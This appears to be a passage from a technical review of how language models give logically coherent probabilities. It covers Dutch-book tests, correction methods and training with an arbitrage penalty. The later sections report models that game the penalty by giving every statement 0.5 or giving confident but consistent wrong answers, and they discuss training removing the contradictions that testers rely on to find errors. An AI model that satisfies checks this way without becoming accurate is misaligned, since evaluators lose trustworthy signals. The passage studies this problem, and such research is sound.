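| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
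| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Correcting with negations nearly removed the contradictions it targeted but made the forecaster less coherent overall and less accurate. The violation doubled on the check that splits "A or B" into two exclusive parts, which is the check closest to a partition sum. One possible reason is that the model gives too little probability to the negations of complicated statements, so the correction gives too much to the statements. That would explain why the violation for "A and B", which must not be too probable, rose from 0.006 to 0.035, while the violation for "A or B", which must not be too improbable, fell from 0.007 to 0.001.

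A correction can make the answer to the original question less accurate even when it improves the total score on the related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to an event that occurs and 0.6 to its negation. The correction lowers the first answer to 0.62 and the second to 0.38. The total Brier penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.29, but the penalty on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.14 because the system averaged a good answer with a bad one.

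The weighted-average correction did better. The average violation fell on all ten checks, and the Brier score improved by 0.012. But the share of negation pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%, so the correction seems to have replaced some large contradictions with a larger number of small ones. Averaging several answers also tends to make forecasts less extreme, which could by itself help an overconfident model. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the system does not reliably improve coherence on checks it was not built for. They suggest comparing it with a model that reasons through the related questions before it answers.

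### Asking about the events together

Another approach is to ask the related questions together so that the model can make its answers agree. This worked for GPT-OSS-120B, whose incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events about a stock's return into one query. It did not help Jev, whose average gap on negation pairs was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item in one request or in separate ones. Combining the questions changed individual answers by 0.0116 on average, about as much as repeating the same request did (0.0118).

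The difference probably comes from how the two models produce their answers. GPT-OSS-120B can reason before it answers and writes its probabilities one after another, so it can choose probabilities for the four ranges and then add them up to get the other ten. Typed-decision models evaluate each question separately by design, so Jev can't adjust its answers to fit each other even when the questions are bundled. An advantage of this design is that the answer to one question doesn't depend on which others are in the request.

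Coherence within one query is little evidence of coherence across separate queries. It shows that GPT-OSS-120B can do the necessary arithmetic, but the same model gives incoherent probabilities when asked about one event at a time. It also doesn't show that the probabilities are more accurate, because the model could start with a poor estimate and fit the rest to it.

A developer could still use the effect. When a customer asks about a rate cut, the software could ask the model about all three outcomes and pass on only the probability of a cut. If another customer asked about a rise, the software would have to reuse the same three probabilities, because a new query might produce different ones. Storing one distribution and calculating every answer from it would guarantee coherence for that partition. But a question about mortgage rates would need another distribution, and the two could conflict.

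Andrews and Sarkar instead infer from their result that if the model is coherent when it considers related events together, training might teach it to think about those events before it answers a question about one of them.

### The linear program as a training penalty

Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training. Like the test, this training doesn't require the correct answers. A program generates a partition and a set of events that combine its outcomes, so the logical relations are known in advance. The model gives a probability for each event, and the linear program finds the most profitable Dutch book. Training then changes the model to reduce that profit.

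The penalty raises the probability of each event the bettor buys and lowers the probability of each event the bettor sells. If the best stake on event i is bᵢ, positive for buying and negative for selling, a small increase in pᵢ changes the profit by −bᵢ times that increase. For the central bank forecast of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the bettor sells a third of a unit on each outcome, so the penalty pushes all three probabilities down equally. When the model also gives 0.8 to "the bank will change its rate", the best Dutch book sells only "no change" and "change". The penalty then lowers those two probabilities and leaves the probabilities of a cut and a rise unchanged until another contradiction becomes the most profitable.

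This direct method requires probabilities read from the output layer, because these change only slightly when the model changes slightly. If the model writes its probabilities as text, the developer can instead use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Andrews and Sarkar suggest basing the reward on the linear program, which scores a whole set of answers exactly. The usual alternative, a second model trained to predict the reward, adds errors.

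Andrews also recommends asking each question in several wordings and penalizing contradictions between the answers. A second model could look for new questions on which the first is likely to fail. But he stresses that the penalty is zero for every coherent set of probabilities, including absurd ones, so penalizing incoherence can only supplement other training.

### Dragonevskiy's experiments

Dragonevskiy tested this kind of penalty and found that adding it to training makes a difference. Starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B, he trained one group of models only to answer factual questions correctly, and gave a second group the same training plus a penalty equal to the profit of a bettor restricted to pairs of statements. The bettor could exploit a statement and its negation, with probabilities p and n, for a profit of |p + n − 1|/2, or the same statement in a Russian and an English format, for half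 the difference between the two probabilities. This stage involved no second model, because these formulas already give the best possible bets.

He repeated each kind of training four times from different random starting points. In the table, "chains" are questions that require linking several comparisons, and the last column comes from a second experiment with ten runs:

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and bettor | Facts, bettor and calibration term |
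|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negation pairs | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit between formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

Training on facts made the model much more accurate but no more coherent. Adding the bettor almost eliminated contradictions on negation pairs, but the four runs differed in ways the averages don't show. One run matched the facts-only models on both kinds of question, while in two others accuracy on chains fell to chance.

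Dragonevskiy identified two ways in which the model in the failed runs left the bettor with no profit without giving informative probabilities. One was to give every statement a probability of 0.5. The other was to give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Partitions of three outcomes would have exposed a model that always gives 0.5, but Dragonevskiy's bettor could bet only on pairs of statements.

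In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a calibration term, a Brier penalty on statements he knew to be true or false. He left statements about invented subjects out of it, since 0.5 may be the honest answer to them. Eight of the ten runs now met his standard for stability. Of the other two, one clearly deteriorated and one narrowly missed the threshold. On average, the models were about as accurate on new facts as the models in the same experiment that were trained only on facts (84.8% against 83.2%).

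Besides adding the calibration term, Dragonevskiy reduced the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3 and kept the best version from each run, judged by accuracy and coherence on separate questions. The lower weight was not essential, because four runs with the original weight also averaged 95.1% on chains. But every run with the calibration term also used the new selection rule, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The repair also makes the method less appealing, because a Brier penalty requires correct answers for at least some of the questions.

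A further test kept the calibration term but removed the bettor. The median profit on negation pairs was 0.118, compared with 0.282 for facts-only training and 0.0015 with the bettor. Correcting each answer separately, as the calibration term does, evidently did not help answers in the two formats agree. The average profit between formats was 0.137, compared with 0.116 for facts-only training and 0.041 with the bettor.

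Training helped even on some questions it had not covered. The profit on transitivity, a rule the bettor had never used, fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, training also reduced contradictions on a new wording of "not", where the median profit was 0.0052, against 0.126 after facts-only training. On the original wording, the median was almost zero. Some pairs still contradicted each other badly, however, since the average was 0.076, which corresponds to a total 0.15 away from 1.

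Dragonevskiy also replaced the formula with a small neural network that learned where to bet. The network divided its stake among four genuine pairs of related statements and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine pairs, up from about half, and reduced the model's contradictions about as well as the formula did. Learning to find related statements matters for ordinary text, where no list of them exists. However, the network made training less steady, and average accuracy on chains was only 73.5%.

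### Near-certainty in a larger model

The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were less encouraging. With the settings from the smaller model, training removed nearly all the profit on negation pairs, but in one of four runs accuracy on facts fell to 51.3%. This drop did not recur in four more runs, two with less weight on the bettor and two with more weight on calibration. These results suggest that the settings need adjusting for each model size, but the runs are too few to show how reliable the adjusted settings are.

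Dragonevskiy later found that the original Qwen2.5-7B, which had looked almost perfectly coherent in his main measurement with a median profit of 0.0001, was already close to certain of nearly every answer before this training. On each type of question, it gave about nine answers in ten a probability of roughly 0.95 or more, or 0.05 or less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was less coherent but also much less certain, so part of the apparent gain in coherence with size may just be greater confidence.

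This does not happen to every model. SmolLM3-3B, from another family, was much more confident about real subjects than about invented ones, as it should be. Dragonevskiy suspects the difference comes from how Qwen's developers trained it to follow instructions. Whatever the cause, a penalty for incoherence does little to make a nearly certain model less certain, because the bettor already earns almost nothing from its answers.

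### Rewarding coherence or accuracy

A developer could also train a model for accurate probabilities and hope that coherence follows. *Rewarding Doubt*, for example, uses a reward based on the log score to teach a model to state how confident it is in its answers. With enough training on every kind of question, a strictly proper scoring rule would lead to coherent answers, because the correct probabilities are coherent. In practice, the incentive to be coherent is weak when contradictions are small. Jev's average partition sum of 1.14 adds only 0.14²/3, or about 0.0065, to its total Brier penalty, compared with subtracting the excess equally from each probability. The same total gives a bettor a profit of about 0.047.

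In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou compare penalizing incoherence with training on the Brier score. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, penalizes a model for the Dutch books that its answers allow under four kinds of logical relation. It produced more coherent probabilities than Brier score training, both on questions like those used in training and on different ones. They conclude that penalizing violations of the probability rules works better than fitting correct answers alone.

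That conclusion is convincing for coherence, and it agrees with Dragonevskiy's test of the calibration term without the bettor. It does not extend to accuracy, because the comparison measures coherence, which one method trains directly and the other affects only indirectly. Dragonevskiy's failed runs show that a model can do very well on coherence while getting worse at answering questions. The two rewards also have different strengths, so a developer can combine them, as Dragonevskiy did.

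### Training on the test

A coherence test is useful for detecting errors because a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong. Training may remove the contradictions without correcting the errors. Paleka and colleagues raise this worry about their own consistency checks, on which a model could learn to score well without forecasting any better.

Dragonevskiy's reply extends the dominance theorem to a bettor who can exploit only small groups of statements. Moving incoherent answers to the nearest set that satisfies the coherence rules for those groups still improves the total Brier score whatever happens, so the most accurate answers available are never incoherent. Penalizing incoherence therefore does not conflict with accuracy once training has found the best answers.

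The reply shows that coherence need not reduce accuracy, but training won't necessarily follow the path in the theorem. For the central bank forecast, the penalty is zero at the projection, but it is also zero if the model becomes certain of a rise. The calibration term is meant to discourage such answers.

Even a perfect projection improves the score by removing the contradiction that would have prompted a tester to look more closely. In Potash's tests, a large gap between a model's direct and implied answers went with larger errors. A tester who corrects only the numbers can keep the original answers and check them for such gaps, but training the model to be coherent leaves no original answers to check. Once a developer has trained a model to close these gaps, a small gap is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

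One safeguard is to keep some coherence checks out of the training. Paleka and colleagues also suggest an opponent that keeps inventing new checks, much like Dragonevskiy's learned bettor. Both would catch a model that had only learned the wording of particular tests. But in Dragonevskiy's first experiment, all four runs with the bettor were more coherent than the facts-only models on the untrained transitivity rule, including the two runs that had fallen to chance on chains. A tester who relied on that check would have preferred those two failed models to the facts-only ones, because their failure showed up only on questions with known answers.
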